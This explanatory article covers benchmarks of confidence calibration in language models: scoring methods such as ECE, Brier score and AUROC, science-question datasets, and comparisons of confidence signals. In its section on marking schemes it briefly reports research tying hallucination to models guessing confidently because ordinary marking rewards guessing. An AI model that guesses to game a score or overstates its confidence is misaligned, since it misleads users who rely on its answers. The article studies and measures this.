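# Benchmarks of confidence calibration in language models: science questions and tool use

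## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

Confidence calibration is the agreement between how sure a predictor is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days is calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Similarly, a language model that attaches probabilities to its answers is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the match also holds at other confidence levels, such as 60% and 95%.

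Researchers test calibration with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. A calibration benchmark records whether each answer is right, as an ordinary benchmark does, but it also records the model's confidence in the answer and compares the two. Some calibration benchmarks use science questions, and others use tasks in which the model calls outside tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Both kinds use the same definitions and scores, most of which come from statistics or from earlier work on image classifiers.

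*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time to argue that calibration should be measured. One has low confidence in the answers it gets wrong, so a user can check those and rely on the rest. The other has the same high confidence in every answer, so its confidence doesn't help a user find the errors. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two models, but it is mostly what developers publish. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figure in the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include a calibration figure.

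### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

The formal definition in general use is the one in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the condition is that among all answers with confidence p, a share p is right. This applies only to a collection of answers, because a single answer given at 0.7 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.7 was the wrong confidence.

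A weaker condition requires only that average confidence equal average accuracy, which is not enough for most purposes. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain before every dry day and 10% before every wet one satisfies it if half the days are wet. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the stricter version to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who in 1982 required the match to hold separately for each group of days given the same forecast.

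The scores below all use one example, in which a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9, and 42 of those answers (70%) are right. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6, and 12 of those answers (30%) are right. Its accuracy is 54%, and its mean confidence is (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.78. Mean confidence is 24 percentage points higher than accuracy, and the literature calls such an excess overconfidence.

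The model is badly calibrated at both levels, but its confidence still helps to find mistakes. The 40 answers at 0.6 contain 28 of the 46 mistakes, while 40 answers picked at random would contain about 18, so someone with time to check only 40 would find more mistakes by checking those at 0.6. Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones in this way, whatever its average level, is said to have good discrimination. A model can discriminate well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse, and much of the difficulty in reading calibration results comes from scores that mix the two.

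### Four ways to obtain a confidence

All the scores are computed from the model's confidence in each answer and whether that answer is right according to the answer key. Confidence can be measured in several ways, and the same model can look calibrated by one measure and overconfident by another.

**Token probability.** A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product over its T tokens:

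$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability a model gives to a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.36. Researchers often correct for this by taking the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.95 again. Neither number is obviously the chance that the answer is right, because both measure the probability of one wording, and the model's probability is split among wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that the whole answer is one token. The largest models it tested were well calibrated in this format, but calibration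 was poorer when the model had to write the option out in full. Those models had not yet had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that this training often pushes nearly all the probability onto a single option.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it, which is called verbalized confidence. For the multiple-choice questions in *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) had each model write one of four letters and a confidence from 0 to 100, with 25 standing for a blind guess. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) instead used a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" and converted its steps to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

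The measured calibration of a model's verbalized confidence depends a good deal on the prompt. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested several prompts on that year's ChatGPT model, using science exam questions. When they asked for one answer and its probability, the calibration error (a score explained below, where 0 is perfect) was 0.234. When they asked for four candidate answers with a probability for each and kept the likeliest, it was 0.065. They also had the model express its confidence in phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", which they converted to probabilities. The error was 0.166 with values from a survey of 123 people, and 0.064 with values fitted to the model's own accuracy on other questions. The model is long out of date, but a figure for verbalized confidence still describes a model together with a prompt, and sometimes with a table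 for converting phrases to probabilities as well.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a method that measures a model's confidence by asking it whether its own answer is true. The model first answers the question. A second prompt then repeats the question with the proposed answer and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the token for "True". Like verbalized confidence, P(True) asks the model about its own answer, but the number comes from the token probabilities rather than from text the model writes. In the original experiments, P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt and tended to lie near 50%. Adding examples improved it, and on short answers it also improved when the model first saw several of its own sampled answers to the same question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models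 trained to follow instructions have more confidence in an answer when the prompt presents it as the model's own output than when the user supplies the same answer.

**Answer consistency.** Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Answer consistency is the share of repeated samples that reach the same answer: if seven runs in ten end in "12.4 joules", the confidence in that answer is 0.7. Measuring it requires deciding which answers count as the same. For arithmetic questions, Müller and colleagues used a follow-up prompt to extract the final number from each of ten long solutions and grouped the solutions by that number. The method does not work well where many different answers are correct. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in programming problems, using a related measure of how varied the samples are. Their larger models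 solved harder problems and also wrote a wider variety of correct programs, so variety was no longer a sign of error. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since a model that makes the same mistake in all ten samples has a consistency of 1.

Token probability and P(True) require access to the model's internals, or at least to its token probabilities. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold these probabilities. Verbalized confidence and answer consistency require only the text, so most tests of commercial models use them. Verbalized confidence adds one line of output, while consistency requires ten or more full answers per question. The two groups of methods overlap somewhat. Tian and colleagues could not see the probabilities inside the commercial models they tested, so they estimated them by drawing ten samples and counting how often each response appeared, which for whole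 answers amounts to measuring consistency.

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that a confidence given before the reasoning estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, averaged over all the solutions it might produce, while one given afterward estimates the chance that the particular answer it produced is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts. Before the reasoning, a confidence of 0.5 is exactly correct. Afterward, the ideal confidence is near 1 for correct attempts and near 0 for incorrect ones. For an agent, which is a model that works in several steps with tools, the confidence may refer to the success of the whole task.

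### The reliability diagram and calibration error

A reliability diagram shows calibration by grouping answers of similar confidence into bins and plotting each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The model in the example has two points, at (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3), both well below the diagonal. Guo and colleagues note that the plain diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point based on three answers looks the same as one based on three thousand.

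Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. In the example the gaps are 0.2 and 0.3, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24.

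That equals the model's overconfidence only because the model is overconfident in both bins. ECE uses absolute values, so an underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one. ffrench-Constant and colleagues therefore also report a signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence.

RMS (root mean square) calibration error starts from the same bins and squares the gaps before averaging:

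$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

In the example, the RMS error is √(0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09) = √0.06, or about 0.245. With the same bins, RMS error is never smaller than ECE. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), a paper on classifiers that adopted RMS error early, prefers it because ECE penalizes large gaps less. The two scores are close in the example because the gaps are similar in size, but they differ more when the error is concentrated in a few answers. If a model is perfectly calibrated on 90 answers and completely sure of 10 more that are all wrong, its ECE is 0.1 and its RMS error is 0.32. Comparing an ECE from one paper with an RMS error from another can therefore suggest a difference between models that comes only from the formulas.

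ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues divide the range of confidence into intervals of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, puts 100 predictions in each bin. Tian and colleagues also use the name ECE, but describe it as an average of squared errors. These choices can determine the result. Suppose that 36 of the 40 answers at 0.6 in the example had been right, instead of 12. Accuracy would then be 78%, the same as mean confidence. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the ECE would still be 0.24, but with one bin from 0.5 to 1, the two errors would cancel and the ECE would be 0. Very narrow bins can overstate error because each holds few answers. Ten answers from a perfectly calibrated model at 0.7 will include exactly seven right ones only about a quarter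 of the time, and because ECE uses absolute values, every chance deviation counts as error. Even a perfectly calibrated model will therefore usually have an ECE above zero on a small test set.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that needs no bins at all. For each answer one takes the difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, squares it, and averages:

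$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, each of the 42 right answers at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and each of the 18 wrong ones adds 0.81. At 0.6, each of the 12 right answers adds 0.16, and each of the 28 wrong ones adds 0.36. The total is 27, which is divided by the 100 answers to give a Brier score of 0.27.

The main advantage of the Brier score is that it rewards honest confidence estimates. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected penalty for stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and ECE is not one.

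The Brier score also splits into two parts with different meanings. Take a group of answers that share a confidence c, of which a share a is right. Their average cost is

$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. Its average over the groups is the square of the RMS calibration error, which in the example is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.06. The second term, which *AugMix* and the older statistical literature call refinement, does not contain the confidence c. In the example it is 0.21 for both groups (0.7 × 0.3 for the first and 0.3 × 0.7 for the second), so its average is 0.21. The two averages add up to 0.27.

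The two parts have different remedies. Miscalibration is easy to correct if other questions of the same kind, with known answers, are available. Histogram binning, one of several methods that Guo and colleagues describe, uses those questions to measure how often the model is right at each level of confidence, then replaces the model's stated confidence with that figure. In the example, 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.6 becomes 0.3. This removes the 0.06 but leaves the 0.21, because relabelling the two groups doesn't show which answers within each group are wrong. Lowering the 0.21 requires confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones, or a model that makes fewer mistakes.

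Since refinement depends on accuracy, Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. A model that guesses blindly among four options and always gives a confidence of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use this as their baseline, and five of their fifteen models did worse. But the blind guesser also scores better than the example model, which gets 0.21 after perfect recalibration even though it is right more than twice as often. A low Brier score is easy to get on very hard questions, because a model can correctly give low confidence on all of them. Kadavath and colleagues saw this with small models on programming problems, where nearly every attempt failed and a good score was almost trivial to get.

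### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. The name comes from a graph that one can safely ignore, because there is an equivalent definition in plain terms. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as how often the bet wins. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. With ties counted as half a win,

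$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

The example has 54 right answers and 46 wrong ones, which makes 2,484 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 42 × 28 = 1,176 pairs, and the two are equal in 42 × 18 + 12 × 28 = 1,092. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,176 + 546) / 2,484, or about 0.69.

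Papers often print only the first term of the formula, which is enough when no two confidences are equal. But verbalized confidences contain many ties, because models tend to write the same few round numbers. Without the half-credit for ties, the example would score 0.47 and look worse than chance.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the example model gave 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, its AUROC would still be 0.69, but it would make 46 mistakes where a user who trusted those numbers would expect almost none.

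### Why papers report several scores

Another model might give the same 100 answers, 54 of them right, but attach a confidence of 0.54 to every one. All its answers fall in one bin, where the accuracy is also 0.54, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.248, which is better than the original model's 0.27. But its confidence contains no information about which answers are right, so its AUROC is 0.5. The table compares this model with the other sets of confidences discussed above, using the same answers in every row.

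| Confidences on the same 100 answers | ECE | RMS calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the original) | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 (recalibrated) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 0.54 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.446 | 0.485 | 0.445 | 0.69 |

The constant model is a standard warning in this literature. Finlay and colleagues give it as their reason for not relying on ECE alone, and Tian and colleagues make the same point with a system that guesses at random between two options and always states 50%. Müller and colleagues observe a related problem in real models. When a model's confidences collapse into a narrow range, ECE mostly reflects how close that range happens to be to the model's accuracy, so it can be low even if the confidences are useless for identifying errors. The Brier score is also better for the constant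 model than for the original, which may be more surprising because it is a proper scoring rule. Properness guarantees only that a model does best by stating its true chances of being correct, not that an informative but inflated confidence will beat an uninformative and modest one.

Kalai and colleagues also object that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. They are responding to Humanity's Last Exam, which reports calibration error on a set of very difficult questions and describes it as loosely indicative of hallucination. A model that is always wrong and gives every answer 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, although it always hallucinates. If the model were always right but still gave every answer 0% confidence, it would never hallucinate, yet its calibration error would be 100%.

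The cases are extreme, but the reasoning is sound, and it also applies to metrics other than calibration error. The first model has a perfect Brier score of 0, and the second has the worst possible score of 1. AUROC is undefined for both, because neither model has both right and wrong answers to compare. Still, a user who discards every answer below some confidence threshold would not be misled by the first model's false answers. Kalai and colleagues grant that such confidence estimates can be useful, but they reply that in many applications it is better to withhold a doubtful answer than to deliver it with a warning, particularly to people who disregard warnings. Calibration error measures the quality of the warnings but does not measure how many false answers come with them.

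Kalai and colleagues propose including confidence in the marking scheme. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so an answer with probability p of being right has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5, a mistake loses one point. A model that acts on the original confidences, 0.9 and 0.6, answers all 100 questions and scores 54 − 46 = 8. With the recalibrated confidences, 0.7 and 0.3, it answers only the first 60 and scores 42 − 18 = 24. With a constant confidence of 0.54, it again answers all 100 and scores 8. At a threshold of 0.8, where a mistake loses four points, the model answers 60 questions and scores −30 with the original confidences, but answers none and scores 0 with either of the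 other two sets. Good calibration is enough to avoid this loss, but the higher score at the 0.5 threshold also requires discrimination. Under ordinary marking, a blank and a mistake both earn 0, so the model has no reason to leave a blank and would score 54 with any of the three sets. Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive to guess for much hallucination, and some benchmarks now count how often a model guesses when it does not know.

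No single number covers all this, so recent papers report several. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports ECE, AUROC, the Brier score and accuracy, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds AUROC to its calibration scores because calibration does not guarantee discrimination. Accuracy should be included because a less accurate model can have an almost equally good Brier score. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103, while a human volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and had a Brier score of 0.105. Müller and colleagues show reliability diagrams next to the ECE and label each bin with its number of answers, so readers can see when nearly all of a model's answers share one confidence.

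## Why are science questions used, and which datasets?

Measuring calibration requires many answers marked right or wrong, and science exam questions make these easy to get. Researchers also argue that the questions range from simple recall to long expert reasoning, that errors build up along a chain of reasoning, and that most users cannot check the answers. Müller and colleagues, whose benchmark combines science and arithmetic questions, give all of these reasons.

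### Automatic marking

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing one letter with the answer key, and a numerical answer by comparing two numbers. Müller and colleagues defend using only such questions to test calibration. If people or another language model judged open-ended answers, the judges' errors would mix with the errors in the tested model's confidence, and nobody could separate the two.

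But automatic marking makes errors of its own. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong answers in the key, and marking programs that reject a right answer because of its format. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited 152 cases from three sets of physics problems and traced 148 to faulty questions or marking and four to the models. Removing the bad questions and correcting the marking raised average scores by 46 percentage points. A model whose confidence matched its corrected accuracy would therefore have looked about 46 points overconfident under the original marking.

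Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the trouble with format, but their answer keys can still be wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions and found 94 where no model chose the keyed answer and at least eight agreed on another. An auditing model, which saw the key but not the other models' answers, found fault with 59 of these questions. In 45 cases it chose the same answer as the agreeing models. The auditor may share the models' misconceptions, so some of the 59 may not be real errors. Wrong keys can be especially harmful in a calibration test, because models that agree on an answer are often confident in it, and each such answer is then scored as a confident mistake.

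### Difficulty, long reasoning and answers that users cannot check

Müller and colleagues sort their datasets into three tiers. SciQ, MMLU and the easy part of ARC test recall, the harder part of ARC requires several steps, and SciBench and GPQA require long calculations or expert reasoning. The models' answers were longest on GPQA, at an average of 2,403 tokens, and shortest on simple arithmetic problems in the middle tier, at 286. A wide range of difficulty is useful because a model may be calibrated on facts but overconfident in calculations, and testing at only one level would not reveal the difference.

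The tiers are only rough labels, though. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) put a question in ARC's Challenge Set if two simple programs both got it wrong. One program searched a large body of web text for a sentence that stated the answer, and the other chose the option whose words occurred unusually often near the words of the question. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" is easy by this rule, since many web pages state that a barometer measures air pressure. "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" is hard. The answer is luster, but "mineral" occurs more often near "hardness".

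A question that these programs get wrong does not necessarily need reasoning. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, found that simple searches returned irrelevant sentences for the Challenge questions, even though the science text released with ARC often contained enough to answer them. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* similarly argues that GPQA mostly tests the retrieval of obscure information. So if a model is worse calibrated on a higher tier, the cause could be unfamiliar facts as well as longer reasoning.

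Errors can accumulate over a long solution. If a solution takes 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A model that based its confidence in the answer on how sure each step looked would be about 30 points overconfident. This fault would be hard to see on short questions.

The steps of a real solution are not independent, since a model may notice and correct an earlier mistake. Datasets that mark only the final answer can show that a model is too confident in its long solutions, but not which step it should have doubted. *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) includes a physical chemistry problem that asks for the ratio of the energy a hot body emits at two wavelengths. GPT-4 wrote the right formula but made an arithmetic error, and its answer was about twice the correct one. When it wrote a Python program to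 do the arithmetic, it put a wavelength in the wrong place in the formula and was wrong by almost 50 orders of magnitude. Both solutions get the same mark when checked against the answer key.

GPQA provides good evidence that some users cannot check a model's answers. Skilled people from other fields, with unrestricted access to the web, answered only 34% of its questions correctly. Someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest among four options would do as well. For such users, the model's confidence is almost the only guide. On SciQ, by contrast, people with web access were right 87.8% of the time and could have looked up most answers.

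A more basic limit of all these datasets is that exam questions have one settled answer. Calibration requires this, because a model can only be "right 80% of the time" if each answer is either right or wrong. But much scientific work has no settled answer. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, note that the outcomes of real research tasks can be ambiguous or impossible to verify, and that several plans may be valid at once. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) observes that tasks of practical importance seldom have short right-or-wrong answers. A model with well-calibrated exam answers might still be far too confident in its interpretation of a messy experiment, and none of these datasets would reveal it.

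### What the datasets contain

The table lists the six datasets, roughly in order of how demanding they are. The human scores come from different kinds of people tested under different conditions, so they are not comparable across rows.

| Dataset | Size | Format | Source of questions | Main demand | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 13,679 | 4 options | Crowd workers, using 28 textbooks | Recall | 87.8% with web access |
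| ARC | 5,197 easy, 2,590 challenge | 3 to 5 options | School exams for ages 8 to 13 | Recall; several steps in the harder part | — |
| MMLU (all subjects) | 15,908 | 4 options | Practice exams and other free online material | Recall, some calculation | 34.5% for crowd workers; about 89.8% for experts (estimate) |
| SciBench | 869, plus 103 exam problems | Free answer, mostly one number | College textbooks and exams | Long calculation | — |
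| GPQA | 448, of which 198 in the Diamond subset | 4 options | Experts in biology, physics and chemistry | Expert knowledge and reasoning | 65% for experts; 34% for skilled non-experts with web access |
| LAB-Bench | Over 2,400 | Options, including one to decline | Papers, databases, laboratory protocols, DNA sequences | Practical research tasks in biology | 73.2% for experts, on four of eight categories |

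*Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017) introduced **SciQ**. Crowd workers saw three textbook paragraphs at a time, chose one and wrote a question about it. A second worker checked the question and supplied three wrong options, up to two of them from a list that a program suggested. The program produced 36.1% of the wrong options in the final dataset. The quality of these options matters because silly ones give the answer away. The multiple-choice version omits the source paragraph, which would make the question trivial.

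**MMLU.** *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) contains questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Calibration studies of science use the questions on subjects such as physics and chemistry. The expert score in the table is an estimate for the whole set, which combines the results of very good exam candidates with guesses where no results existed. The paper also reported that GPT-3's average confidence could differ from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. Graduate students collected the questions from free websites, so later models may well have been trained on many of them, and a model's confidence in a memorized answer is a poor guide to its confidence in a new one.

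For SciBench, Wang and colleagues tried to limit overlap with training data by extracting problems from textbooks in PDF form. They also added a set of university exam problems, which are less likely to be in training data. The 869 textbook problems each require a single number as the answer, and 309 of them are mathematics problems from books on calculus, statistics and differential equations.

**GPQA.** David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA, which appeared in 2023, to resist web searches. Its name stands for "graduate-level Google-proof question answering". Domain experts wrote the questions, of which there are 448 according to LLM Stats. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer them, as did PhD candidates in other fields, who had an incentive to do well. According to LabIndex, an online guide to benchmarks, the experts' accuracy was 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes that were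 clear in retrospect.

Most tests of current models use the Diamond subset. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, the subset contains questions that the expert validators answered correctly but at most one of three non-experts did. Human scores on Diamond therefore partly reflect how the questions were picked. Sources also disagree about these scores. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* applies the 65% figure to Diamond, whereas LabIndex gives 81.3% for experts on that subset. Both figures are too low for a rule that required every expert to be right, so the selection presumably allowed some mistakes.

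**LAB-Bench.** This benchmark, from 2024, tests practical tasks in biology, such as finding a result in the full text of a paper, looking up a database entry, working out why a laboratory protocol failed, or planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA. A model may decline a question for lack of information, so the results come as three figures. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers, precision is the share of those answers that are right, and accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly, with a declined question counting as a failure. Hence

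$$\text{accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{precision}.$$

The results on database questions in *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) show why the separation is useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, answered 25.4% of the questions and was right on 50.6% of those it answered. GPT-5.4 answered 74.2% and was right on 50.5% of those. Their precision was almost the same, but their accuracies were 12.8% and 37.5% because Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined much more often.

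### How the format changes what is measured

With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that is purely guessing should state 25% confidence, not 0. Lucky guesses can also lower AUROC. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with 100% confidence, then guesses on the other 40 with 25% confidence and gets ten right. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is only about 0.93, because the ten lucky answers have the same confidence as the 30 wrong ones. If the same questions required free-form answers and its guesses never succeeded, the model could state 0% on those 40 and reach an AUROC of 1 without being any better at recognizing which questions it can answer.

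The floor also depends on how researchers present the options. Müller and colleagues show a model one option at a time and ask whether it is correct. With one right option in four, a model that always answered "incorrect" would be right 75% of the time.

Free answers have no such floor. In *EMBL AI Librarian*, GPT-5.4 answered 91 LAB-Bench questions about the literature without seeing the options or having access to papers. It was right on 17.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and it answered every question although it was allowed to abstain. Options also let a model detect a mistake when the value it calculates isn't listed, and it can sometimes eliminate the wrong answers without being able to produce the right one. Laurent and colleagues, who also built the original LAB-Bench, call its multiple-choice format a concession to easy grading. Their new version mostly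 requires free answers, and accuracy is 26 to 46 percentage points lower. It is unclear how much of this drop comes from the format, because the new tasks are also more realistic and often require models to find the right paper or file.

Letting a model decline to answer changes the measurement more fundamentally, because it tests a decision instead of a probability. A model may decline because it assigns its answer a 10% chance of being right, or because it assigns a 70% chance but its threshold for answering is higher. The model in the earlier example has 0.9 confidence in 60 answers and 0.6 in the other 40. If it answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its precision is 54%. If it declines whenever its confidence is below 0.7, its coverage is 60% and its precision is 70%. Its probabilities, and therefore its calibration, are the same in both cases.

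The human comparison on LAB-Bench is therefore hard to interpret. Across four categories, experts answered 88.0% of the questions and GPT-5.4 answered 85.9%, but the experts' precision was 83.0% and the model's was 58.3%. GPT-5.4 may be overconfident, but a model that correctly estimated its chance of being right at 58%, and considered such an answer worth giving, would behave in much the same way. Distinguishing these possibilities requires either asking for a probability or stating the penalty for a wrong answer in advance, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

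### Saturated datasets

GPQA Diamond is saturated, meaning that the best models answer nearly every question correctly and the dataset no longer distinguishes between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Vals AI ranking of September 1, 2026 with 95.45%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, which collects results from several testers, listed a best score of 96.4% by late November.

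For accuracy, saturation mainly makes the ranking of the top models uninformative. It is worse for calibration, because we want to know how confident a model is when it is wrong, and there are hardly any wrong answers left to examine. A model with 95.45% accuracy on the 198 Diamond questions gets only nine wrong. If it had high confidence in six of those nine answers, the best estimate would be that it is highly confident in two thirds of its errors, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 93%.

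High accuracy also makes it easy to get a low calibration error. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would be only 4.5 points overconfident at this accuracy, which is not much more than the sampling error of about three points either way. It would look well calibrated, even though its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

Some of the nine errors may not be errors. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of GPQA questions may be invalid, which would be about 16 questions in Diamond. That is more than nine, so the models evidently give the expected answer to some of the doubtful questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for suspicious questions by comparing the answers of weaker and stronger models, and flagged six of 165 from GPQA. On these six, weaker models tended to answer almost at random, while stronger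 ones chose the same "wrong" option. A faulty answer key would produce this pattern, but so would a question designed to mislead, and GPQA's writers meant to include such questions. With so few errors, a few disputed answers could determine whether a model appears confidently wrong.

How much this matters depends on the model. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the open models that Müller and colleagues tested, scores 50% on Diamond in the Vals AI ranking, which leaves 99 errors to study. LAB-Bench is only partly saturated. Laurent and colleagues report near-perfect or superhuman results in some categories, but GPT-5.4 without tools averages 50.5% on the four categories above. For the strongest models, researchers have mostly turned to harder questions, especially those in Humanity's Last Exam.

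## Which confidence signals hold up on science questions that need long reasoning?

Open models still get many questions wrong on GPQA and the older science datasets. These models also expose their token probabilities, so researchers can compute every kind of confidence for the same answer. Müller and colleagues did this on a large scale and found that only answer consistency tracked accuracy closely. In most of the models, verbalized confidence and P(True) did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and token probabilities were often clustered near 100%.

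### Two experiments

The first experiment tested token probability alone, in up to 20 models. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text. Others had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training to act as an assistant, and some of these had also learned to reason at length before answering. Each model answered 25,316 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC, GPQA and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Each question followed three worked examples, and the model's confidence was the probability of the letter it chose.

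In the second experiment, 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models wrote long answers to questions from seven datasets: MMLU, ARC, SciQ, GPQA, SciBench, GSM8K and SVAMP, which contains arithmetic problems with distracting details. Müller and colleagues stored the responses and computed four signals from each one, so that all the signals were compared on the same answers. Three of the signals were verbalized confidence, P(True) and answer consistency. The fourth, claim-conditioned probability, takes the most likely alternatives to each token and uses a second model to sort them into those that keep the meaning and those that contradict it. A token's confidence is the probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning, divided by the total probability of both groups. The confidence of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' confidences.

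In this experiment, each prompt asked the model to reason about whether a single option of a multiple-choice question was correct, instead of asking it to choose among them. This prevents a preference for the letter A, or for whichever option comes first, from affecting the result. For example, ARC's question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it has four options: luster, mass, weight and hardness. The model answered each of the four prompts ten times, which makes 40 responses to one question. They might have come out as follows.

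| Option | Judged correct | Judged incorrect | Right judgments | Wrong judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luster (the right answer) | 9 | 1 | 9 with consistency 0.9 | 1 with consistency 0.1 |
| Hardness | 3 | 7 | 7 with consistency 0.7 | 3 with consistency 0.3 |
| Mass | 0 | 10 | 10 with consistency 1 | none |
| Weight | 0 | 10 | 10 with consistency 1 | none |

The consistency of a response is the share of the ten that reach the same verdict. The answer key is used only afterward, to check which judgments were right, here 36 of the 40.

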